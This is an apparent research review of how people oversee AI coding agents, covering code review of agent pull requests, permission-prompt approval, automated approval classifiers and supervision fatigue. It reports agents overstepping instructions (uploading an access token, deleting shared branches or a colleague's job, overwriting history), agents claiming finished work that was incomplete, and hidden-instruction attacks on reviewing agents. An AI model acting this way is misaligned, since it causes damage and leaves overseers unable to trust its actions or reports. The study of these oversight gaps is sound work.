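About 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Leaving out instructions to agents and messages to other automated systems, Duma and colleagues' counts work out at about 43 human comments for every 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 for every 100 human-written ones. Many of the remaining comments say only "thanks" or "looks good to me". Duma and colleagues did not allow for the size or difficulty of the changes, so some of the difference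 may come from agents getting simpler jobs. Still, a manager who measures oversight by counting human comments would be including many instructions to AI tools.

Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because a silent approval can't be distinguished from no review at all. The study by He et al. counted silent approvals as human review. If it had counted only written comments, the share of pull requests with human review at the company studied would have been 21% by the end of the period, not 68%. Comparing review rates between firms or studies therefore requires checking how each one defines review.

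Review of agents' work has become more common in some public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked a separate collection of GitHub projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes merged in these projects had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. The opposite happened at the company. One possible reason for the difference is that volunteers who maintain a public project have no output target and can leave a pull request unmerged for as long as they like, though the data do not test this.

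Their result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the change. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as an author checking their own work. The engineer in the opening example was in this position with all three of her pull requests. She knew what she had asked for, which a stranger would not, but she also wanted the work finished.

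Studies disagree about how many rounds of review agents' changes need. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found in 278,790 review conversations that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues at their own company found no difference in rounds once they compared changes by the same author and of similar size. Differences in author and size may therefore explain part of the 11.8%. These figures cover finished changes, not the actions people approved while the agents were working.

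### Why people read less closely

Agarwal and colleagues looked for possible causes of such trends in what engineers write publicly. They collected 38,709 blog posts and Reddit threads, used a language model to sort the claims in a random sample of 3,100, and then worked out by hand how those claims fit together. This produced a map of causes that practitioners believe in, which other researchers can now test.

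Many of the writers start with the amount of code there is to review. A reviewer with more to read gives each change less attention. One writer says an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in a couple of weeks is "skimming, not reading". Several also complain that reading generated code for hours tires them more than writing code would have, and a tired reviewer has less patience for the next change.

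Faults in agent-written code are also harder to spot because the code looks tidy. Reviewers have long used untidy code as a warning that the author may not have thought it through, but agents write tidy, conventional code even when the logic is wrong. As one writer puts it, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones." Some reviewers compensate by distrusting everything an agent writes and reading "every line like it's a puzzle", but this takes longer, and they are already short of time.

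Agents' code also comes without an author who can explain it. A reviewer can ask a colleague what an odd-looking check is for, but often has to infer the purpose of an agent's change from the code and then judge whether the code serves that purpose. If the agent misunderstood what the change was for, the reviewer can infer the same wrong purpose and conclude that the code is correct.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that these causes can reinforce one another. A person who skims learns less about the system, so the next change is harder to judge and skimming becomes more tempting. The explanation is convincing and fits the doubling of silent approvals at He and colleagues' company, but it is still a theory built from opinions. People who write about code review online tend to have strong views about it, some sell review tools, and a language model may have written some of the posts.

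*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said that they start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human-written one, and that they consider the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent. Yet they reported much the same range of checks for both. Reviewers may well be wary of agents' code without checking it any differently, though the survey recorded only what people said they do.

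### More code than finished software

If people cannot check code as fast as agents write it, some of the extra code should get stuck before it reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. It used the earlier year because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately.

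Activity rose most in the measures closest to writing code and least in those closest to releasing it. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and opened about 150% more pull requests. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

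Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, as with left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that code (C) and human effort (H) count equally and both start at 1. Output is then (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only about 26%.

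The pattern fits a human bottleneck, but the study includes no observations of people reviewing code, and reviewing is only one of the human tasks between a commit and a release. Counting releases can also miss growth in output, because a team that publishes a new version every month can put three times as many changes into each one without publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues' evidence from app marketplaces partly addresses this. They found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not grown in any of them. Either many of the new apps were poor, or users had not found them yet.

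At the company He and colleagues studied, the proportion of pull requests that were merged barely changed while the volume tripled, because software took over much of the checking that would otherwise have held them up. The two studies do not conflict, because code can be merged without leading to products that customers want. But they suggest that a firm can remove the review bottleneck if it is willing to merge code that people have not read.

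### Should people stop reviewing code?

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks that firms should do this openly. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), he writes that review should find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge within a team and keep colleagues aware of changes. He argues that agents can now serve all of these purposes more cheaply. He notes that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing other people's code, and that authors often wait more than a day for a response.

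Monperrus is most critical of the arrangement most firms have drifted into, where agents write code and people must approve it. He argues that reviewers cannot trace the logic of hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve changes because the tests pass and the code looks right. The review queue also grows as agents improve. He proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person only if its confidence is low or the change crosses a set risk threshold. People would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

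Monperrus's prediction about the queue fits the company that He and colleagues describe well. His claim that human review gives no real assurance is weaker, because people there were commenting on more changes than ever. Monperrus offers no new experiment, and his main evidence is that agents can repair known faults in existing software, whereas a reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has reported.

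In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents find bugs in code review. They collected real bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked an agent to review that pull request without mentioning that it contained a bug. Their public test set has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its five most serious comments. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

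Human reviewers score 50% on the same test only because the researchers built it from equal numbers of bugs that people caught before the merge and bugs that they missed. The more useful figure is 82.1%, the share that human reviewers and the best agent found together. Of every 100 bugs, the agent alone would miss about 28, people alone would miss 50, and the two together would miss about 18. On these numbers, a firm that could use only one kind of review should choose the agent. A firm that has both and drops the people would let through over 50% more bugs.

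This probably overstates what people would add in a busy firm. Many of the human reviews date from before agents, when reviewers had less to read, and a reviewer who skims will not catch half the bugs. The combined score also assumes that people review just as well after an agent has commented. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-generated reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The benchmark also makes the agents look better than they are, because it doesn't penalize false alarms and cannot include bugs that nobody has found yet.

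The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private code of one large company. Bugs there were less often visible in the change itself, so a reviewer needed to know how the rest of the system worked. The agents also missed more bugs in large pull requests, which AI tools may make more common, and in pull requests meant to fix other bugs. Yang and colleagues suspect that an agent reviewing a fix concentrates on whether the fix works and checks less for what else it might break. Monperrus, however, lists bug fixes among the routine changes that agents can sign off.

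Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are ready to work without human reviewers only on narrow changes that could do little harm. Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, so the disagreement is about the large group of ordinary features and fixes in between. On bugs alone, his case gets stronger with each new model. Three other considerations count against it, and better bug-finding helps with some of them more than others.

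#### Errors that the writer and the checker share

If similar models write and review the code, the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the writer, as Monperrus accepts. Yang and colleagues give an example from Selenium, a tool for testing websites. The description of a change and a comment in the code both stated what the code was supposed to do, but the code did something else. The author's claim misled every model the researchers tested, and all of them approved the change. An agent that is confident in a wrong answer does not call in a person.

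Monperrus proposes having several different models review each change and requiring them to agree. When Yang and colleagues pooled reviews from three different models, the share of bugs found rose by only 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points over a single model, at more than three times the cost. Three reviews from the same model did slightly better. The agents in this test pooled their findings, whereas Monperrus would have them vote, but the result gives little reason to expect that variety alone will solve the problem. The benchmark may understate the problem, because its changes go back to 2015, so people wrote many of them, and it does not test whether agents overlook the mistakes that agents tend to make. Human reviewers can also share an author's mistaken assumptions, but an attacker cannot steer them with instructions hidden in a code comment. Monperrus acknowledges that there is no full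 defence against such attacks on agents.

#### Knowledge that reviewers pick up

People learn a system partly by reading each other's changes. Monperrus argues that an agent can explain each change better than a busy colleague would, and that teams can replace the lost conversation with mentoring and pair programming. But an explanation only helps someone who reads it, and a person who no longer has to approve the change has less reason to read it. The writers whom Agarwal and colleagues studied worry that a team can end up with code that nobody understands well enough to own, which engineers call cognitive debt. Yang and colleagues found that agents were better at catching severe bugs, while human reviewers were better at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, which is roughly what one would expect if those reviewers also had to maintain the code.

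But this argument applies only when reviewers read the work. A reviewer who silently approves work after a ten-second glance learns as little as if the approval had been automated, so a firm where most human reviews have become glances has already lost much of the learning it would be trying to protect.

#### Someone to answer for the change

The practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* wanted a clearly accountable person behind each AI-written change who could explain it and show that it had been tested. Monperrus would assign such a person to regulated and high-risk code. For other code, he argues that firms can govern an agent's approval like any other automated check, and that questions of privacy or fairness belong in product planning and later monitoring.

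A reviewer's signature on a pull request gives colleagues someone to ask when the change breaks something at night, although signing is a poor time to discover that a product invades people's privacy. The reviewer can give a useful answer only if they read the change before signing it. At He and colleagues' company, the typical reviewer was signing twice as many changes as before.

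## Why do people approve agents' actions without checking them?

A reviewer can leave a pull request for later, but a permission prompt stops the agent until somebody answers it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a typical prompt in Claude Code shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The user can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for similar commands, or "No". Some prompts also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Most of these options let the command run, and some also reduce the number of later prompts. Many read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, run without a prompt.

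A "Don't ask again" approval can last longer than a user in a hurry expects. For a command that runs tests, Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same codebase. The rule matches the wording of the command, but the tests themselves may be different next month.

Code review would not have caught some of the incidents that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports from the company's internal log, because reading the code an agent writes does not reveal everything else it does. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from the shared copy of a codebase.

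A log would help people check an agent's actions after approving them, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did. For many of the others, the permission prompt may be the last time anyone looks at an action.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people use that opportunity. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

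Testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers caught almost nothing that the software missed. The software blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the software had allowed. It follows that both caught 137 commands and neither caught 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% with the software alone to 89.6%. In code review, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that people caught many bugs that the best agent missed. A firm that keeps this kind of click-through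 approval as a second check behind the software can expect it to add very little protection.

There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, and it published the study to explain why it was about to make that alternative the default. The testers weren't risking their own systems, and they could reasonably have assumed that any command was safe to run in a test environment. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been answering quickly from the start.

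The software's 89% needs similar care, because software that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for this study. In its March post, however, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, so the software does not block indiscriminately. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to recognise than a case in which an agent exceeds its instructions while trying to complete its task. The version tested in March missed 17% of 52 real cases of this second kind. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

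The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog about language models, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that the software still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that use hidden instructions.

The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands an engineer would catch on her own firm's systems. But the true figure would have to be nearly four times as high for people to catch even half of them. Anyone defending permission prompts as a safeguard needs a study in which people catch far more dangerous commands while busy with real work.

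### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In March, the company put the figure at 93%. It considers such a high rate a sign that many users click by reflex. It contrasts this with the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting a task, 39% of which users reject.

The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's data does not by itself show that people approve actions without checking them. If one prompt in a thousand asked for something dangerous, and users read every prompt perfectly and refused only the dangerous ones, they would approve 99.9% of prompts. If dangerous prompts are that rare, most of the refusals in the data must have other causes, such as the agent going in the wrong direction. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% said they had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because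 it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A plan is written in ordinary language before the work begins, and it concerns what the user wants. She may reject it simply because she prefers another design, without thinking it dangerous. The 39% figure does suggest that people read plans and form opinions about them, but it doesn't show how many commands they should have refused. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer was known.

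The approval rate also leaves out people who no longer see prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and experienced users turn on auto-approve more often than new ones. Other users have written standing rules that allow particular commands, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in mid-2026. One active user in twenty had a rule that allowed any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that auto-approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. According to the paper, some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

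Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model rated how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with automated approval.

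This only weakly supports the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often each kind of session was flagged.

### Developers who check code but not actions

Wu and colleagues asked developers about both kinds of checking, so the two habits can be compared in the same person. They recruited for five weeks in August and September 2026, through social media (mainly LinkedIn) and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Participants could earn $6 for a valid response, and many of the 583 submissions were probably not honest attempts. The researchers first removed 122, including incomplete answers, duplicates, failed attention checks and five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed 251 people from the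 social media group who had finished a 20-to-30-minute questionnaire in under 13 minutes. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses by hand and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". That left 203 developers, about 64% of them in the United States.

Such strict screening may have excluded some genuine respondents who answered quickly, and it may have missed some fake ones. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups, which is reassuring because none of the Prolific participants had answered too fast.

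The survey asked how often people approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for access to the internet or to connected services, at 36%. Overall, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of the seven types without close review.

The share was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A manager therefore can't infer much from careful code review about how someone handles permission prompts. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve an action without checking it when it involved destructive commands, sensitive files, private data or changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives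 people something concrete to check.

Developers who knew about the risks of agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review. Of the 147 who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such incident or concern. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. After the adjustment, the odds of lax approval were still 2.76 times as high in the first group. The plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 5.8, because the second group was so small.

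This is a correlation from a single survey, so it does not show that learning about an incident makes people careless. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may pay less attention to prompts because they watch the agent's output instead, and 57% did say they watched it and stepped in when needed. People who admit to knowing about incidents may also be more willing to admit their own shortcuts. Still, the result gives firms little reason to expect that a talk about past accidents will make staff read prompts. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types.

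Some of the habits these answers describe may be sensible, since approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is not a mistake. The survey also did not ask which actions people had approved in advance through standing rules, so two developers who gave the same answer may have been asked to approve very different actions.

People also say they are more careful than the planted command suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. These were different people from Anthropic's testers, working on their own tasks. But if nearly half of all developers really read prompts carefully, a refusal rate of 13.6% for a clearly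 dangerous command is hard to explain.

### Habituation

Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning or request that a person sees repeatedly. Computer security researchers described it long before coding agents existed. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of that research, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes the same decline in brain scans, where the response to an image weakens as the image repeats. People habituate without deciding to, which may be why knowing about the danger does not prevent it.

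A permission prompt differs slightly from those warnings because the command in it changes each time. But the frame, the question and the keys stay the same, and people nearly always give the same answer. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

In Anthropic's experiment, the share of testers who did not approve the dangerous command fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, which is consistent with habituation during the session. But about 83% approved it even early on, so most of the failure occurred before testers had seen many prompts. If attention can collapse after three exposures, some of these testers had already stopped reading. Others may have learned to approve prompts without reading them from years of cookie notices and installation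 dialogues.

### Rare danger

People are worse at finding things that are rarely there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and many attempts to reduce it have had little success.

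Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat the effect as a shift of criterion, meaning a change in how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. Someone who has seen only harmless cases needs a stronger reason to raise the alarm. Feedback on permission prompts could easily shift people's criterion in the same direction. After a user approves a command, the agent nearly always gets on with the job, and if the approval was a mistake, the user may never find out.

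A worked example shows how rare dangerous prompts can seem to one engineer and how many can reach a whole firm. If a firm has 200 engineers who each answer 50 prompts a day on 220 working days, together they answer 2.2 million prompts a year. The share of dangerous prompts is also an assumption, so the table uses three values. It assumes that the testers' refusal rate of 13.6% and the software's blocking rate of 89% hold outside the experiment.

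| Assumed share of dangerous prompts | Dangerous prompts a year | Approved, if people decide | Allowed, if the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,200 | about 1,900 | about 240 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 220 | about 190 | about 24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22 | about 19 | 2 or 3 |

In the middle row, someone in the firm approves a dangerous command almost every working day. Many of these commands would do no lasting harm, because they fail or someone restores a backup. But each engineer sees only about one dangerous prompt a year among 11,000, so an engineer who approves everything is right about 9,999 times out of 10,000.

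Reading each prompt for ten seconds would also take the engineer a little over eight minutes a day, or about 28 hours for each dangerous command. For the firm, that time is well spent if the command would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have deleted a temporary file. The engineer has to do the reading every day, while the firm or its customers bear most of the loss when a dangerous command gets through. Skimming may therefore be reasonable for her even when it is bad for the firm.

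Rarity cannot explain all of the failure, however. People in the search experiment still found 70% of the targets when only 1% of the images contained one, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The numbers are not strictly comparable because looking at images and reading commands are different tasks. But the searchers only had to look for the target, whereas the testers were trying to complete a coding task.

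### Divided attention and the cost of stopping

A permission prompt interrupts a developer who is in the middle of other work. She has to remember what the agent was doing, work out why it needs this command, decide whether to approve it, and then find her place again in her other work. The ten seconds in the example don't include any of this. When several agents are running at once, the prompts also come from different tasks. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that reading them all defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there was no way to go through them all.

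Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated approval than under the previous default. The figure is the vendor's own, but it suggests how much waiting a developer avoids by switching the prompts off.

Saying no also takes more effort than saying yes. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, selecting "Yes" lets the agent continue, while selecting "No" without a comment in the main conversation stops it until the user says what to do next. The user can keep the agent working by giving a reason for the refusal, but has to think of one and type it. Acting on a vague doubt about a command therefore creates work that ignoring it usually doesn't.

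### Prompts that are hard to judge

Many developers try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to deal with too many prompts, but it only works if people can tell at a glance which requests are dangerous.

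People often can't tell from an approval prompt what an agent's action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, which gives less information than a diff or a plan. In 31 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. To check the request, a developer would have to open the file first.

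Sometimes a mistake is hard to spot even when the approval prompt shows the full command. In another incident that Anthropic adapted from its log, a user told an agent to cancel her job on a shared cluster. The agent looked for jobs with similar names, picked the closest match and tried to delete it. A prompt for that deletion would have looked exactly like what she had asked for. To catch the mistake, she would have had to compare the name with that of her own job and consider that the job might belong to a colleague.

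People judge approval requests better when the requests are easier to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action refused about 60% of those seven.

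That is more than four times the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, but the wording is only one of several possible reasons. The unwanted actions were common, the day had only 18 prompts, and the participants had no other work to do. Overstepping a request is also different from running a dangerous command. Most participants refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 30 of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would have welcomed that call.

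In Yan's experiment, people did not check more closely when they saw fewer prompts. For a second group, software allowed eight of the harmless actions automatically, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of them for actions that went too far. They approved 46% of those actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The difference may be due to chance, but the second group should have done clearly better if the only problems were the number of prompts and the rarity of danger. Participants in both groups said they felt highly in control.

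## What does supervising agents do to the working day?

Besides approving commands and reviewing code, people who work with agents have to brief them, monitor them, judge whether the results are usable and restart them if they aren't. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots — Without Getting Manager Pay* repeats an account that Sinda Khenine, a software and AI engineer at the appliance maker Electrolux, gave to Business Insider. She picks the models, gives them context and rules, checks their work, decides whether to rerun a job, and combines the output of several agents into a product. Agents have helped her write more code and start a company, but she spends less time on the hands-on engineering she loved. She also manages people, and says that agents can be more demanding because they need a lot of setup and continued attention.

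Restarts are a regular part of the job. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% reported losing progress when an agent's context, the text it is working from, unexpectedly reset. In the same survey, 41% often saw agents claim to be done when parts of the task were missing or broken.

Agents appear to save auditors a great deal of time, but auditors still have to judge what the agents produce. In CNA's *More Singapore workers managing bots as firms ramp up AI use*, Ong Zhi Chuan, a senior manager at the accounting firm EY, says he directs agents to analyse his staff's working papers while he does something else. The analysis takes about three minutes, not counting the time he needs to judge the results, whereas reviewing the papers in detail himself would probably take two hours. EY Singapore's head of assurance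 says that regulators expect human judgement and that the tolerance for AI errors is "almost non-existent". If Ong checked every finding against the papers, he would still spend much of the two hours. If he didn't, he would be relying on the agents much as the engineer in the opening example relied on her tests.

Observer's *Automation Fatigue* (2026), a commentary, describes software in customer contact centres that suggests what staff should say during a call. An experienced worker has to listen to the customer while deciding whether to follow, adjust or ignore each suggestion. The software advises a person instead of acting alone, so it is not an agent in the sense used here, but it divides attention in a similar way to supervising an agent. Software may also write the call summary afterwards, but managers often fill the time saved with more calls.

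It is hard to say how much of a working day supervision takes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex, the company's coding agent, running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile recently ran about 71 hours of agent work a day by using agents in parallel. Some of those hours may pass while the employee is asleep. Anthropic's figures are more relevant, but they come second-hand from Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. The share of the company's agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months, but this does not show how many working hours people spent on those tasks.

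### Eight months at one company

For *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what happened to the working day at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Harvard Business Review published the article in February, and the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted it. From April to December 2025, they observed people at work two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 long interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

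People took on a wider range of tasks. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers did engineering work. Much of this created work for engineers, who had to review what colleagues had made with AI, finish incomplete pull requests and coach people who were "vibe-coding" (building software by describing it to an AI tool). They often did this in chat threads or at someone's desk, outside any formal review.

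Work also spread into breaks. Starting a task took only a typed sentence, so people sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks. Some realised later that their breaks no longer left them rested. People kept more tasks going at once, for example by writing code themselves while AI produced an alternative version, or by running several agents in parallel.

These changes reinforced one another. Suppose a product manager uses AI to attempt a small coding task that she would once have passed to an engineer. She starts it before lunch because that takes only a minute, then has to check on it between meetings. It works, so her colleagues come to expect that speed, and she relies on AI more to keep up, which lets her attempt even more. Meanwhile, an engineer has to repair her code in addition to doing his own work, which may give him a reason to hand more of his work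 to agents.

The product manager is invented, but Ranganathan and Ye describe the same cycle: faster work raises expectations, which makes people rely more on AI, which widens the scope of what they take on. No manager had to order the longer task list or the lunchtime prompts, because the cycle itself led people to do more.

In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said she was most surprised by the difference between how people felt in the moment and how they felt overall. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and new abilities. When they thought about their work overall, they sometimes described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. The same person could therefore answer a survey differently depending on whether the question was about a task or about the week.

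Ranganathan and Ye observed some of these habits directly, which makes their account stronger than one based only on interviews. But they studied a single company, had no comparison group and described the research as still in progress. They also relied partly on people's memories of how they had worked before AI, and the company may have become busier for other reasons. Their article gives no count of extra hours or errors. The general claim in its title needs evidence from many more workplaces, including some where people can't choose to do someone else's job.

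Simon Willison wrote that he often runs two or three projects in parallel and gets a lot done, but that after an hour or two his mental energy for the day feels almost gone.

### "Brain fry"

A month after Ranganathan and Ye's article, Harvard Business Review published a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies by Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had felt mentally tired from using or overseeing AI tools more than their minds could cope with. Participants described a buzzing feeling or a mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. A finance director who had been going back and forth with AI could no longer tell whether the resulting work made sense, and had to leave it until the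 next day.

The 14% figure includes anyone who had felt this way even once, so it does not mean that this share of AI users is worn out on a given day. The question also specifies AI as the cause, but someone tired after a long day with several tools can't easily tell what tired them. Even if everyone in the sample used AI, 14% would be about 208 people, so the differences between occupations, from 6% in legal jobs to 26% in marketing, are based on small numbers of people.

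People whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). Harvard Business Review reports that workers who thought their organisation expected them to get more done because of AI also had higher fatigue scores. This is consistent with the role of expectations in Ranganathan and Ye's cycle, though a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the expectations or the fatigue came first.

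People with brain fry also reported more mistakes. The Decoder describes this as 39% more major errors, but Search Engine Journal explains that they scored 39% higher on a measure of how often they made such errors. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), for instance, a rise from 1.5 to about 2.1 would be a 39% higher score, but it wouldn't show how many more errors people made. Nobody checked these reports against records. Exhausted people may make more mistakes, but people who have just made a serious mistake may also be more likely to say they are exhausted.

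Perceived productivity rose as people went from one AI tool to three and fell among those who used four or more. Rogelberg writes that it "plummeted", but the researchers wrote only that it dipped. They counted tools but recommended limits on the number of *agents* one person oversees. The engineer in the opening example had three agents running but might have been using only one tool, so she can't learn from the survey how many agents are too many.

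The survey also found that burnout scores were 15% lower among people whose repetitive work had been taken over by AI, although their mental fatigue was no lower. The researchers define burnout as chronic stress with emotional exhaustion, and brain fry as a short-term overload of attention. AI could plausibly relieve burnout by removing dull tasks while causing brain fry by adding outputs to check.

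BCG sells advice on introducing AI, and the article's remedies include redesigning jobs and training staff, which firms pay consultants to help with. BCG therefore has a commercial reason to present the strain as real but manageable. That doesn't make the results wrong, but another group should repeat the survey before anyone bases a staffing rule on it.

### Less work, but more demanding

In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 83% of respondents agreed that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Making sense of code they had not written was most often rated this demanding (59%), followed by keeping track of what had changed in different files, sessions or agents (58%) and not knowing whether the output was right and complete (57%).

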